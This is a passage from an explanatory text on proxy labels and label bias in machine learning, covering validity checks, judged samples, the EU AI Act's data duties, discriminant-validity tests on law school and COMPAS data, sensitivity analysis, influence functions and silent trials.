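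Convergent validity can give false comfort if the measures share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as crimes. They also acknowledge that predictive and hypothesis validity overlap, and some researchers merge them. (There is a statistical test of discriminant validity, but it needs a trained model.)

Jacobs and Wallach sensibly stress that validity is a matter of degree, but this leaves a team without a fixed threshold for accepting a target. Counting how many validity tests the target passes would be a mistake. Medical spending looks plausible as a measure of need, agrees with other measures based on cost, and predicts later illness to some extent. But spending also reflects access to care, and this failure of content validity was enough to make it a bad target.

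The same questions apply to newer kinds of label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the seven forms to examine language models as judges.

### Dataset documentation and the EU AI Act

These answers are of little use if they stay in one engineer's notebook. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, which contains written answers about why and how somebody collected the data and what uses it suits. For a proxy label, the most useful entries are the original purpose of the record and the name of someone who knows how staff fill it in. A datasheet for the enrolment records might include the fact that they do not separate transfers from dropouts, so the next team would not have to rediscover it.

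Many datasets lack good documentation. Sambasivan and colleagues traced some data cascades to poor documentation, which shows a need for datasheets but not how well people complete them. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also calls most documentation frameworks purely descriptive and proposes adding a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measures that a team can calculate from the dataset alone. These measures may reveal a suspicious pattern, but they cannot establish label bias on their own.

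The European Union's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and education. Article 10 requires providers to have data governance practices that cover where the data came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, and what the provider assumes the data measure. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Stating what the data are assumed to measure is close to writing down Y and Y*. But *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that the rules do not define how to detect or correct bias, so a provider could formally comply with a fairly shallow check.

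These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation has postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The data governance duties are unchanged. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

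### Checking labels on a judged sample

Documentation can show that transfers count as non-enrolment, but not how many there are. To estimate the number, the team can sample cases and have people establish Y* for each one as carefully as possible. At the university, staff could phone 400 current and former students and ask what happened. The sample should include students with each label.

| Label | Students | Judged | Had dropped out | Estimate for all |
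|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 1,500 | 150 | 90 | 900 |
| Enrolled | 8,500 | 250 | 10 | 340 |

In these invented figures, each student judged in the top row stands for 10 students, and each in the bottom row for 34. The general formula is

P(Y* = 1) = P(Y = 1) × a + P(Y = 0) × b

where a is the share of flagged cases (those with Y = 1) that are right, known as the label's precision, and b is the share of unflagged cases that are wrong. Here it gives 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.04 = 12.4%, or 1,240 dropouts. A team that phoned only the students without an enrolment record would learn that 40% of those labels were wrong, but would never discover the other 340 dropouts, who make up more than a quarter of the total.

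Missed cases are harder to count because they are scattered through a much larger group. With 10 found among 250, the estimate is 340, but the true number could plausibly be between about 130 and 550. If the team can make more calls, many of them should go to enrolled students. The team should also sample enough people from each group it cares about to see whether the errors differ between groups.

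Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows how much missed cases can distort an estimate. The study used 35,618 LinkedIn job postings to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. A small language model read each posting and labelled the job as remote or not. About 95% of the jobs it labelled remote were remote, judging by the posting's text. But with these labels, remote jobs appeared to pay only about 9% more than similar on-site jobs. After Farahat corrected the labels using a judged sample, the figure was about 15%, so the first estimate was nearly 40% too low.

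The model missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings were usually for better-paid jobs. The misses therefore tended to move better-paid jobs from the remote group to the comparison group. To separate the effects of the two kinds of error, Farahat treated the employers' markings as correct and changed the labels in several ways.

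| Labels used | Extra pay for remote jobs |
|---|---|
| Employers' own markings | 16.2% |
| Language model | 9.0% |
| Language model, false positives removed | 8.0% |
| Language model, misses removed | 16.5% |
| Language model, same number of misses chosen at random | 13.7% |

The error disappeared when the misses were removed, but removing the false positives did not help. About two-thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed, and a third from how many it missed. Labelling more postings would not have reduced the error.

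The study used the label to estimate a pay gap, but the same fault would matter in training a model. The language model identified 55% of the remote jobs among the shortest postings and 37% among the longest. A system trained on its labels would underestimate how likely long postings are to be for remote jobs.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Farahat's corrected estimate relies on 650 judged postings, and its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%, which includes the uncorrected 9%. Stronger evidence comes from the employers' markings, which the correction did not use and which gave a similar result for all 35,618 postings. But those markings contain errors too. Among the jobs that the language model seemed to have wrongly labelled as remote, 86% were remote according to the text, and the employer had not ticked the box. The results also come from one dataset and one fairly small model.

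#### How to draw and read the sample

A simple random sample finds few of the errors that matter. Farahat calculates that 250 random postings would contain only about 18 missed remote jobs. The study instead divided the postings into ten bands by how likely the model was to label them as remote, given facts such as the industry, and sampled labelled and unlabelled postings from each band. After a small pilot, it sampled more from the groups where errors could affect the result most.

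Even finding no errors is informative if the sample is large enough. About 28,500 postings had neither the label nor any keyword suggesting remote work, and Farahat's readers checked 336 of them and found no remote jobs. If a share p of the whole group were remote, the chance of finding none in n random postings would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so with 336 postings the remote share is probably below 0.9%, which could still be about 250 jobs.

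The people judging the cases should not see the outcome that the team will later compare with the label. Someone who believes that remote jobs pay well may be more inclined to call a well-paid job remote, and the sample would then seem to confirm that belief. When a reader judged 200 postings with the salaries visible, the "remote" verdicts followed pay about three times as closely as when the same reader judged them with the salaries hidden, though with so few postings this is only suggestive. At the university, interviewers who know a student's grades may be too quick to decide that a struggling student has dropped out.

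Hiding information can also remove too much. Farahat first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6–12% of postings this removed the words showing that the job was remote. Deleting only the amounts solved this.

The judges also need a written definition of Y*. Farahat used two judges, a person and a language model, whose answers matched on only 67–73% of postings before their differences were resolved. Most disagreements were about what counts as remote, such as whether a job with two days a week at home does. If the judges cannot agree on Y*, its definition is still incomplete.

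### Four levels of checks at Meta

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a software package that Meta uses to decide whether a proxy is good enough. It needs some cases where both Y and Y* are known, and checks them at four levels:

- Representativity: do these cases resemble the whole population?
- Unit: does Y match Y* for individual cases?
- Estimate: do Y and Y* lead to the same conclusion about a total or an average?
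- Domain: does the relationship between them hold across different periods, places or experiments?

A proxy that is unreliable for individual cases can still be useful in aggregate. One Meta team wanted to know how its experiments affected unpaid bills, which take more than 60 days to show up. A model's early predictions were too noisy for individual cases, but they got the direction of the effect right in 23 of 27 comparisons. The team now uses them to decide whether an effect is good or bad, but not to measure its size. Accuracy on average would not be enough for choosing which student gets a tutor, because errors about individual students would affect who gets help.

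Darmon and colleagues describe six uses at Meta, and in two of them every candidate proxy failed. In one of these two, a team wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had judged about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a review queue full of accounts already under suspicion. The candidate proxies were a larger-scale human review and two language-model classifiers.

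An unrepresentative queue can severely distort results. Suppose suspicious accounts make up 5% of a platform but 60% of its review queue. If 50% of suspicious accounts and 1% of the others are scams, about 30% of the queue would be scams, compared with 3.5% of the platform. The team can correct for this by weighting each account by its type's share of the platform divided by that type's share of the queue.

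At Meta, weighting lowered the experts' estimate of the scam rate from 31.9% to 3.0%. The human review had agreed well with the experts on the cases in the queue, but after weighting it caught only 17.3% of scams, and the language models caught about 30%. The team rejected all three and turned to combining several proxies. A common correction, which adjusts a proxy by its average error in the judged cases, would have given a scam rate of 10.7%, because it assumes those cases are representative.

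Even the 3.0% is uncertain. A few accounts had such large weights that the check for representativeness failed, so the queue could not represent the platform however the team weighted it. Darmon and colleagues also altered the published figures to protect confidential information, so only the broad pattern is reliable. A team that draws its own sample avoids most of the weighting problem because it knows each case's chance of selection and does not have to estimate it afterwards.

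The other rejection concerned ad quality. Meta wanted to train a model to personalise ads for each user, but for privacy reasons it had no quality measure for individual users. None of the proxies passed the checks, which stopped the company from deploying a model trained on a biased one. This is the clearest case of such checks preventing a wrong target from reaching users, though the report comes from the package's own developers, who give few details.

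Darmon and colleagues found that the hardest part was often getting Y and Y* for the same cases. Teams had not always recorded the proxy in advance, and the two quantities were often stored in separate systems. It is much easier to plan for this before a project starts than to fix it later.

### When nobody can judge the intended quantity

A judged sample helps only if someone can establish Y*. A reader can usually look up whether a job is remote, but about half of the postings that the model missed did not mention working arrangements. Farahat coded these as undetermined and calculated the results under two assumptions about them. This works when the doubtful cases are few or make little difference to the results.

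Farahat notes that nobody ever observes the true value of some quantities, such as sentiment or uncertainty, so there is nothing to compare the labels with. An expert who reads a family's file cannot see abuse that nobody reported. The university's staff can find out by phone whether a student dropped out, but not whether tutoring would have kept the student enrolled. They could ask experienced advisers for their opinion, but the team would then be checking one proxy against another.

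Guerdan and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis for such cases, to find how large the label error would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose that 20% of students from poor families and 10% of other students are not enrolled the next autumn, and the team concludes that poor students drop out more. If every non-enrolled student from the richer families had dropped out, and no enrolled student had, then more than half of the non-enrolled poor students would have to be transfers or temporary absences to overturn that conclusion. Advisers may be able to say whether that is believable, even if they cannot say what happened to each student.

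## Testing a trained model before it is used

After training a model, a team can examine its predictions as well as the labels. The usual test on held-out records compares the predictions with more of the same labels, so it cannot expose a wrong target. To find one, the team has to compare the predictions with something else, such as a different outcome or the predictions of another model given less information.

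### Scoring a model on several outcomes

Many organisations record more than one outcome related to Y*. A child welfare agency may record confirmed abuse, new referrals, foster care placements and hospital stays. Guerdan and colleagues recommend outcome cross-validation, which means training a model on one of these proxies and measuring how well it predicts the others. If a model trained on new referrals also predicts which children will need hospital treatment, it has probably learned something about danger to children and not only about which families people report.

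Researchers in education, criminal justice, child welfare and health care have used this method. One example, the comparison of models trained on medical costs with models trained on chronic conditions, showed why a team should check the other outcomes separately for each group.

How much such a check can prove depends on how the second proxy relates to Y*. Let d be the chance that the proxy records a real case, and f the chance that it records a case that isn't real. If d and f are the same for two groups, then among people with the same score

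gap in the proxy = (d − f) × gap in Y*

A gap in the proxy therefore implies a gap in Y*, but seeing no gap in the proxy is much weaker evidence that Y* has none. Suppose that, at a certain score, 30% of group A and 40% of group B are ill. A good proxy, with d at 90% and f at 5%, would show a gap of 8.5 percentage points. A poor one, with d at 55% and f at 45%, would show a gap of 1 point, which most samples are too small to detect.

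Mhasawade and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of 10,000 cases. They trained a model on a biased proxy, and it was equally well calibrated for both groups when they tested it on that proxy. When they tested it on two unbiased proxies, they found a difference between the groups, which was smaller on the noisier proxy.

The logic reverses if the proxy is a cause of Y*, as high blood pressure is of stroke. If the groups differ in Y* only because they differ in the proxy, equal rates of the proxy guarantee equal rates of Y*, but a gap in the proxy does not prove a gap in Y*.

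Like a check of convergent validity, outcome cross-validation cannot find a fault that all the proxies share. Biased proxies can also make a good model look bad. In another simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, both available proxies were biased, and a model trained on Y* itself appeared to treat the groups unequally when evaluated against either proxy.

### Does the model predict something it should not?

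A hospital or university may also want evidence that a model does not mainly predict something else, such as race. The statistician Amanda Coston proposes a formal test of this property, called discriminant validity, in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*.

The user of the test divides outcomes into permissible ones, which are reasonable proxies for Y*, and impermissible ones, which the model should not predict. For a law school's admissions model, grades and passing the bar exam could be permissible, and race and gender impermissible. For a tool meant to detect depression, chronic pain could be impermissible because it needs different treatment. A model can pass even if it has some ability to predict an impermissible outcome, since race can be correlated with Y* in an unequal society, but it must predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible ones.

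The test begins by turning the model's score, s, into a separate probability for each outcome. It uses a method called Platt scaling, which fits the curve

P(outcome = 1 | s) = 1 / (1 + e^(A·s + B))

with different values of A and B for each outcome. The team fits these values on one set of held-out records and then uses another set to calculate how wrong each probability was for each person. One common measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the model gave that a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 10%, the loss is 2.30.

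With one permissible outcome, the team calculates a difference for each person:

Δ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible outcome

A positive Δ means the model predicted the permissible outcome better for that person. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. It then adds up the ranks, counting a rank as negative if its Δ was negative. For example, if three people have differences of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their ranks are 3, 2 and 1, and the total is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The model passes if the total is higher than chance would plausibly produce for a model that predicts both outcomes equally well.

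With several permissible outcomes, the team ranks each person's losses, giving the best-predicted outcome rank 1, and averages the impermissible outcome's rank across people. With three permissible outcomes and one impermissible one, the average would be 2.5 if the losses were interchangeable. The team then runs a permutation test, shuffling each person's losses among the outcomes many times and counting how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one. If this happens in k of B shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if it happens in 4 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is 0.005 and the model passes.

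A team that tests several models or several impermissible outcomes has more chances to pass by luck. Coston therefore uses Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others.

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because the test limits how often a bad model passes but not how often a good one fails. Suppose a team tests 100 bad models and 100 good ones, and 95 of the bad ones fail. If the sample is small, 60 of the good ones might fail too. Of the 45 models that pass, 40 would be good, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that a model is good. But of the 155 that fail, 60 would be good. Coston therefore calls a failure inconclusive and recommends collecting more test data before questioning the choice of target.

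### The law school study

Coston applied the test to a public data set from the US Law School Admission Council. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year law school grades would be above the median.

| Outcome | Correlation with the model's predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Overall law school grades | 0.27 | 0.65 |
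| Passing the bar exam | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Race (white or not) | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.004 | 0.50 |

The model passed the test for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people and the worst-predicted for 5%. Coston also trained a model with a method meant to remove information about race. This reduced the correlation with race from 0.39 to 0.10, but the model still failed.

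A serious objection to this use of the test is that about 93% of the people in the sample were white, so anyone could "predict" race well without knowing anything about a particular person. Assigning everyone a 93% chance of being white gives an average log loss of about 0.25. For an outcome that is true of half the sample, such as having above-median grades, the best constant guess gives 0.69.

The effect is large enough to produce both verdicts. If the model's scores were random, Platt scaling would give everyone the same probability for each outcome, equal to how common that outcome is. As long as passing the bar was less common than being white, race would be the best-predicted outcome for all the white people (93%) and the worst-predicted for everyone else (7%), close to the 91% and 5% that Coston found. If 90% of the sample passed the bar and 56% were of one gender, gender would have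 an average rank of about 2.8, above 2.5. Given enough people, random scores would therefore pass the test for gender and fail it for race, as the real model did.

Coston writes that calibrating the predictions separately for each outcome keeps differences in base rates from distorting the comparison. Calibration does remove one distortion, because the raw predictions centred on 50% and so were far from an outcome true of 93% of people. Without calibration, the model passed the test for race. But calibration also builds each outcome's base rate into the predictions, so a lopsided outcome such as race has a low loss from the start.

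The paper's appendices do not compare the losses with those of a constant guess, and one of their results supports the objection. When Coston treated high family income as the impermissible outcome, the model failed again, although its AUC for income was only 0.54, barely better than chance. For 92% of people, the loss was lower for income than for grades. About 8% of the applicants had a high income, so a constant guess would have produced the same result.

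The finding about race has better support from other figures. AUC does not depend on how common an outcome is, and the model's AUC was much higher for race than for any permissible outcome. The average losses point the same way. The loss for race was 0.50 lower than the loss for first-year grades, and base rates explain about 0.44 of this. The remaining 0.06 means that the scores reduced the loss for race by more than they reduced the loss for grades. (An appendix puts the white share at 94%, which would make the remainder about 0.03.)

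The model trained to hide race, however, had an AUC of 0.64 for race, about the same as for passing the bar, so its failure may mostly reflect the base rate. A fairer test would subtract the loss of a constant guess from each outcome's loss before comparing the results.

Even the comparison of AUCs may exaggerate the problem. Coston notes that grades can depend on which school a student attends. Someone with excellent test scores may get average grades at a demanding school, which would weaken the link between scores and grades without affecting the link between scores and race. The data set was also missing some records, particularly those of non-white applicants.

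### The recidivism results

Coston also tested the COMPAS risk score, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome and being under 25 or being Black as the impermissible ones. Many recidivism models rely heavily on age, so Coston wanted to know whether the score did more than identify young defendants. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

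The score clearly failed the test for age. It narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, although the appendix lists the same comparison as a pass.

Base rates could explain the result for age. Suppose that 21% of the defendants were under 25 and police re-arrested 45% of all defendants, figures that fit the published error rates. Guessing the same probability for every defendant would then give a loss about 0.17 lower for age than for re-arrest, and the difference in the study was only 0.14. The scores would therefore have reduced the loss for re-arrest slightly more than the loss for age. Base rates affect the comparison with race less because about half of the defendants were Black.

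Coston states that passing the test would not have made COMPAS valid, because a model can predict re-arrest better than race even when re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime. The data also cover only defendants whom judges released, but courts would use the score for all defendants.

The test would also miss some kinds of label bias. A model that predicts medical spending would probably pass with race as the impermissible outcome, because it predicts spending well and race poorly. Its fault was that the same spending reflected different amounts of illness in each group. The test works better for a model that has learned to detect some other quantity, but only if the team has thought of that quantity and has records of it.

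### How much label error would change a conclusion?

A team with no better outcome to test against can still use sensitivity analysis, as in the example of the dropout labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, developed a version for risk scores. Their central quantity is

α = P(Y* = 1) − P(Y = 1)

which is the share of a group who reoffended without being caught. They assume that there are no wrongful arrests. To keep the explanation simple, they also treat the records of Black defendants as complete, so that α represents the extra hidden reoffending among White defendants. A supplement drops this second assumption.

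Nobody knows which people reoffended without being caught, so the method calculates the lowest and highest share of reoffenders the tool could have missed. Suppose police re-arrest 400 of 1,000 White defendants, and the tool had rated 200 of those 400 as high-risk. It seems to have missed 50% of reoffenders. If α is 10%, another 100 people reoffended without being re-arrested. The tool missed 200 of 500 reoffenders (40%) if it had rated all 100 as high-risk, and 300 of 500 (60%) if it had rated none of them as high-risk.

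In the COMPAS data from Florida, an α of 12% would make the reoffending rates of Black and White defendants equal. When Fogliato and colleagues set α to this value, most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores made the disparities in error rates larger. The gap in missed reoffenders would shrink only if the tool was better at identifying hidden reoffenders than recorded ones, which they consider unlikely. Some people had argued that the unequal error rates were only a by-product of unequal re-arrest rates, in which case equal reoffending rates might have evened them out.

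The AUC was even less certain. It was about 0.69 for White defendants when measured against re-arrest. If α is 5%, the AUC for reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and if α is 12%, it could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

COMPAS had also appeared to be calibrated by race. In one statistical test, an α of 4% could overturn that finding if the hidden reoffenders had certain scores, and an α of 7% might overturn it whatever their scores. In another test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to overturn it if they all scored 8 out of 10, where the observed gap between the groups was already largest. When the researchers limited how many reoffenders could be hidden at any one score, 30 were needed.

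The figure of 20 is a worst case. It shows how little it takes to make a difference statistically significant, not that the scores would be badly wrong. The direction of the hidden error also matters, and it probably differs between drug offences and violent ones, as described earlier.

The same method can cast doubt on a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it appeared to overestimate the risk of White offenders. An α of only 3% would be enough for the score to be calibrated. In a more flexible test, the apparent bias could disappear if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. Officials who lowered White offenders' scores to match the arrest records might therefore introduce a bias.

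Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a general tool for such calculations. The user draws a diagram of how the label, the prediction and the group are related, and sets a limit on how often Y can differ from Y*. The program then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure consistent with the data. It reproduced the COMPAS ranges that Fogliato and colleagues had derived by hand. It can also handle selective labels and the effects of an organisation's own policies, separately or together.

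The team applied the tool to 14 data sets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. They judged that 69% had a proxy label problem and that all had at least one of the three problems. Measures that depend on the outcome were fragile. For example, one model was trained on the Adult income data to have equal error rates for two groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and 5% of the population was missing, the true difference between the groups' error rates could be as large as is mathematically possible.

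The most robust measure was demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. It was robust partly because it does not use the label, which also means it provides no evidence that the predictions are right.

Fawkes and colleagues caution that unrealistic assumptions can make the results look much more certain than they are. For example, if every reoffender in a group has the same chance of arrest, the recorded reoffenders are like a random sample of all reoffenders in that group. The tool then misses the same share of recorded reoffenders as of all reoffenders, so the range of possible values shrinks to a single number. But this assumption fails if people with high scores live where there are more police. The researchers recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others one at a time to see which ones most affect the result.

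A team can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much label bias would matter, but not to detect the bias. The team needs other evidence, such as a judged sample or a survey of victims, to decide whether the real amount is likely to be larger.

### Models that see only what the staff did

A different kind of test can show whether a model might be relying on the judgement of the staff it is supposed to help. The team trains a second model using only traces of what the staff did, and checks how close its performance comes to the full model's.

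In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested a model that used hospital charges. The charges show which tests a doctor ordered, such as a blood test or a heart scan, but not the results. The researchers used data from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. Their model had the charges from the first day, demographic details and other facts known at admission. They compared its AUC with published results for models that used full medical records, including laboratory values and doctors' notes.

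| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges model used no test results, yet in predicting deaths it achieved 87% of the full model's improvement over guessing. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest treating such figures as a minimum that a model should exceed before anyone claims it can guide doctors. They describe a doctor who orders a test because a dangerous condition is possible and gets a normal result. The doctor is reassured, but a model that relies on the order may still report a high risk.

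The comparison was uneven because the full-record models came from only two hospitals, and the charges model often had much less than 24 hours of data because a patient's first day ended at midnight. Similar AUCs also do not prove that two models use the same information, since doctors order tests in response to the same symptoms that appear in the full records. A team can get clearer evidence by training both models on the same patients and checking whether the full-record model predicts better for patients whose doctors were not yet concerned.

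Research findings can have the same weakness as predictions. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff took more measurements from sicker patients.

The method could also work outside hospitals. A team could test whether a child abuse screening tool mainly flags families who use many public services by training a model on only the number of contacts each family has had with those services. If this model did almost as well as the full tool, the team would have good reason to suspect that the tool mainly flags such families.

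This kind of test helps find misleading inputs. It reveals a wrong target only indirectly, when the stripped-down model predicts so well that the label seems to depend on what the staff did. It would not have revealed the asthma problem, which arose because treatment affected the outcome.

### Tests at unfamiliar sites

A model that has learned one hospital's habits should do worse at a hospital with different habits. If a team has data from five hospitals, it can train five models, leaving out a different hospital each time and testing on that hospital. Mixing the patients from all five and holding back a random fifth would not test for this problem, because the model would have seen every hospital during training. It might learn to recognise which hospital a patient came from, as the X-ray network did with its images, and still score well.

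Performance may drop at the new hospital because its patients are harder to diagnose, or appear to drop because there are too few cases for a reliable estimate, so a drop does not prove that the model used a shortcut. A good result is less reassuring if the new hospital uses the same equipment and routines as the old ones, so the team should choose sites that differ in the practices it is worried about.

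These tests miss a wrong target if every site records the same wrong thing. Where sites record the label differently, a test may reveal a problem without identifying its cause. In the earlier example, defendants in Memphis and Nashville offended at the same rate, but a model trained in Nashville would predict about twice as many re-arrests in Memphis as occurred there. The team might conclude that the model overestimated the danger in Memphis and lower the scores there, when in fact police there made arrests less often.

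### Finding individual mislabelled examples

Some methods look for wrong labels one at a time. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case would change if a particular training example had slightly more weight. For training example j and test case k, the formula is

influence of j on k ≈ −∇L(k) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(j)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which shows how an example's loss changes as the model's internal numbers change, and H is the Hessian, a table describing how sharply the average loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving example j more weight would make the prediction for k worse. If the same example worsens predictions for many of the cases the model gets wrong, its label may be incorrect. The formula avoids the need to retrain the model thousands of times, each time with a different example removed.

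In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) planted labelling errors to test whether influence functions could find them. They took 11,791 images of handwritten fours and nines and relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the planted errors and only 0.4% of the other images, so roughly 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

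Influence scores worked much less well on chest X-rays. The researchers relabelled 20% of the images that showed fluid around the lungs as "no fluid". The relabelled images tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images also scored high. In one example, three of the ten training images scored as most harmful had been relabelled, only slightly more than chance would produce. The network had 11 million adjustable numbers, so the researchers used only its last layer to keep the calculation manageable, which may have made the scores less reliable.

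Both experiments also had reliable test labels, which real projects often lack. Jørgensen and colleagues planted errors only in the training data, so they could use the test labels to find where the model had gone wrong. If the same doctors had mislabelled the test images in the same way, a model that repeated their mistakes would have appeared correct.

The method also depends on most similar examples having the right label. If 80% of the nines had been labelled "four", the correctly labelled nines would have been unusual, and the method would probably have flagged them instead. It therefore suits scattered errors, or a group whose labels are wrong more often than others but still mostly right. It cannot detect a label that measures the wrong thing for every example. For example, every bill in the medical spending data could be accurate, so there would be no mislabelled patients to find.

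### Silent trials

In a silent trial, an organisation runs the model on new cases as they arrive but hides the predictions from staff. It timestamps each prediction and later compares it with the outcome. Epic's sepsis model was tested this way at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

A silent trial can reveal problems that are missed when a model is tested on old records. For example, a diagnosis code may carry the date of admission even though a clerk entered it after the patient went home. A model trained on these records would seem to have the code on the first day, but in live use the field would still be blank then. The trial also shows whether predictions arrive early enough to be useful, and whether patients or recording habits have changed since the team collected its training data.

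The test has to last long enough to include a reasonable number of important cases. A hospital that sees five cases of a condition a week needs about 20 weeks to observe 100, and longer if it wants 100 from each of several groups.

A silent trial cannot reveal a wrong target on its own, because the new labels come from the same source as the old ones. But it gives the team a chance to collect better labels. The university in the earlier example could store its predictions in the autumn, then phone a sample of students a year later to find out who had really dropped out. Ideally, it would choose the sample in advance and include students with low scores as well as high ones.

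A silent trial also cannot show what will happen when people act on the predictions. During a silent trial of the pneumonia model, doctors would have kept treating asthmatics as before, so the prediction that these patients were at low risk would have looked correct.

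## What repairs a wrong target and what does not

A team that discovers a wrong target can keep the label and collect more records, add features, or require equal results for different groups. More records only help the model estimate E[Y|X] more precisely, which is no use if E[Y|X] is the wrong quantity. Extra features and fairness requirements can also fail, and sometimes they make predictions of Y* worse.

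### When an extra feature does harm

Engineers often give a model every feature they have, expecting training to ignore the useless ones. This is sound if the label is Y*, or differs from it only by noise unrelated to the features. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that it can be a mistake when the label is biased.

They compare two models trained on Y, one using the features X and the other using X and an extra feature Z. Suppose the larger model is linear in Z, meaning its prediction is some function of X plus c × Z, where c is a fixed nonzero weight. The smaller model then has the lower squared error against Y* if, among people with the same X, Z correlates with Y and Y* in opposite directions, or does not correlate with Y* at all. Training fits c to Y, so in these cases Z moves the predictions the wrong way or adds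 irrelevant variation.

Their main example is about crime. X is a person's past arrests, Z is the level of policing in their neighbourhood, Y is future arrests and Y* is future criminal behaviour, all scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, that past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4, and that the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In a model like this, it is the product of the strengths along each path between the two quantities, added up over the paths:

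- Past arrests and neighbourhood: 0.4
- Past arrests and future behaviour: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Past and future arrests: 0.4 × 0.4 through the neighbourhood, plus 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 through behaviour, which makes 0.224

Subtracting the part that past arrests account for gives the covariances among people with the same arrest record:

Cov(Y*, Z | X) = 0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064

Cov(Y, Z | X) = 0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = +0.310

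The figure is negative even though the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour. If two people each have five past arrests and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offences and will probably commit fewer in future. A model trained on arrests correctly predicts that this person is more likely to be arrested again. A judge who reads the score as a risk of crime would wrongly conclude that this person is also more likely to offend.

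Opposite signs guarantee that Z does harm, but Z can also do harm without them. For a linear model, the theorem implies that adding Z changes the squared error against Y* by

c × (Cov(Y, Z | X) − 2 × Cov(Y*, Z | X))

where the covariances are averages over X. Z therefore helps only if its covariance with Y* has the same sign as its covariance with Y and is more than half as large. If the neighbourhood affected behaviour with a strength of 0.2, for example, both covariances would be positive, and leaving the neighbourhood out would still be better. Including it starts to help at a strength of about 0.38.

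### An assumption about something unrecorded

A team can calculate the covariance with Y from its records, but it usually has to assume the covariance with Y*. In the arrest example, suppose instead that policing affects arrests with a strength of 0.24 and the neighbourhood affects behaviour with a strength of 0.4. (The 0.4 link between past and future behaviour now excludes what they share through the neighbourhood.) The total link between neighbourhood and arrests is still 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the arrest records would follow exactly the same pattern. But the neighbourhood's covariance with future behaviour, given past arrests, would be +0.27 instead of −0.06.

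The table gives the mean squared errors in both situations.

| Model trained on arrests | Error against future arrests | Error against behaviour, if the neighbourhood affects only arrests | Error against behaviour, if it affects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.82 |

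The larger model predicts behaviour worse than no model if the neighbourhood affects only arrests, but it is the best of the three if the neighbourhood affects both arrests and behaviour. A team with only arrest records could not tell which situation it was in.

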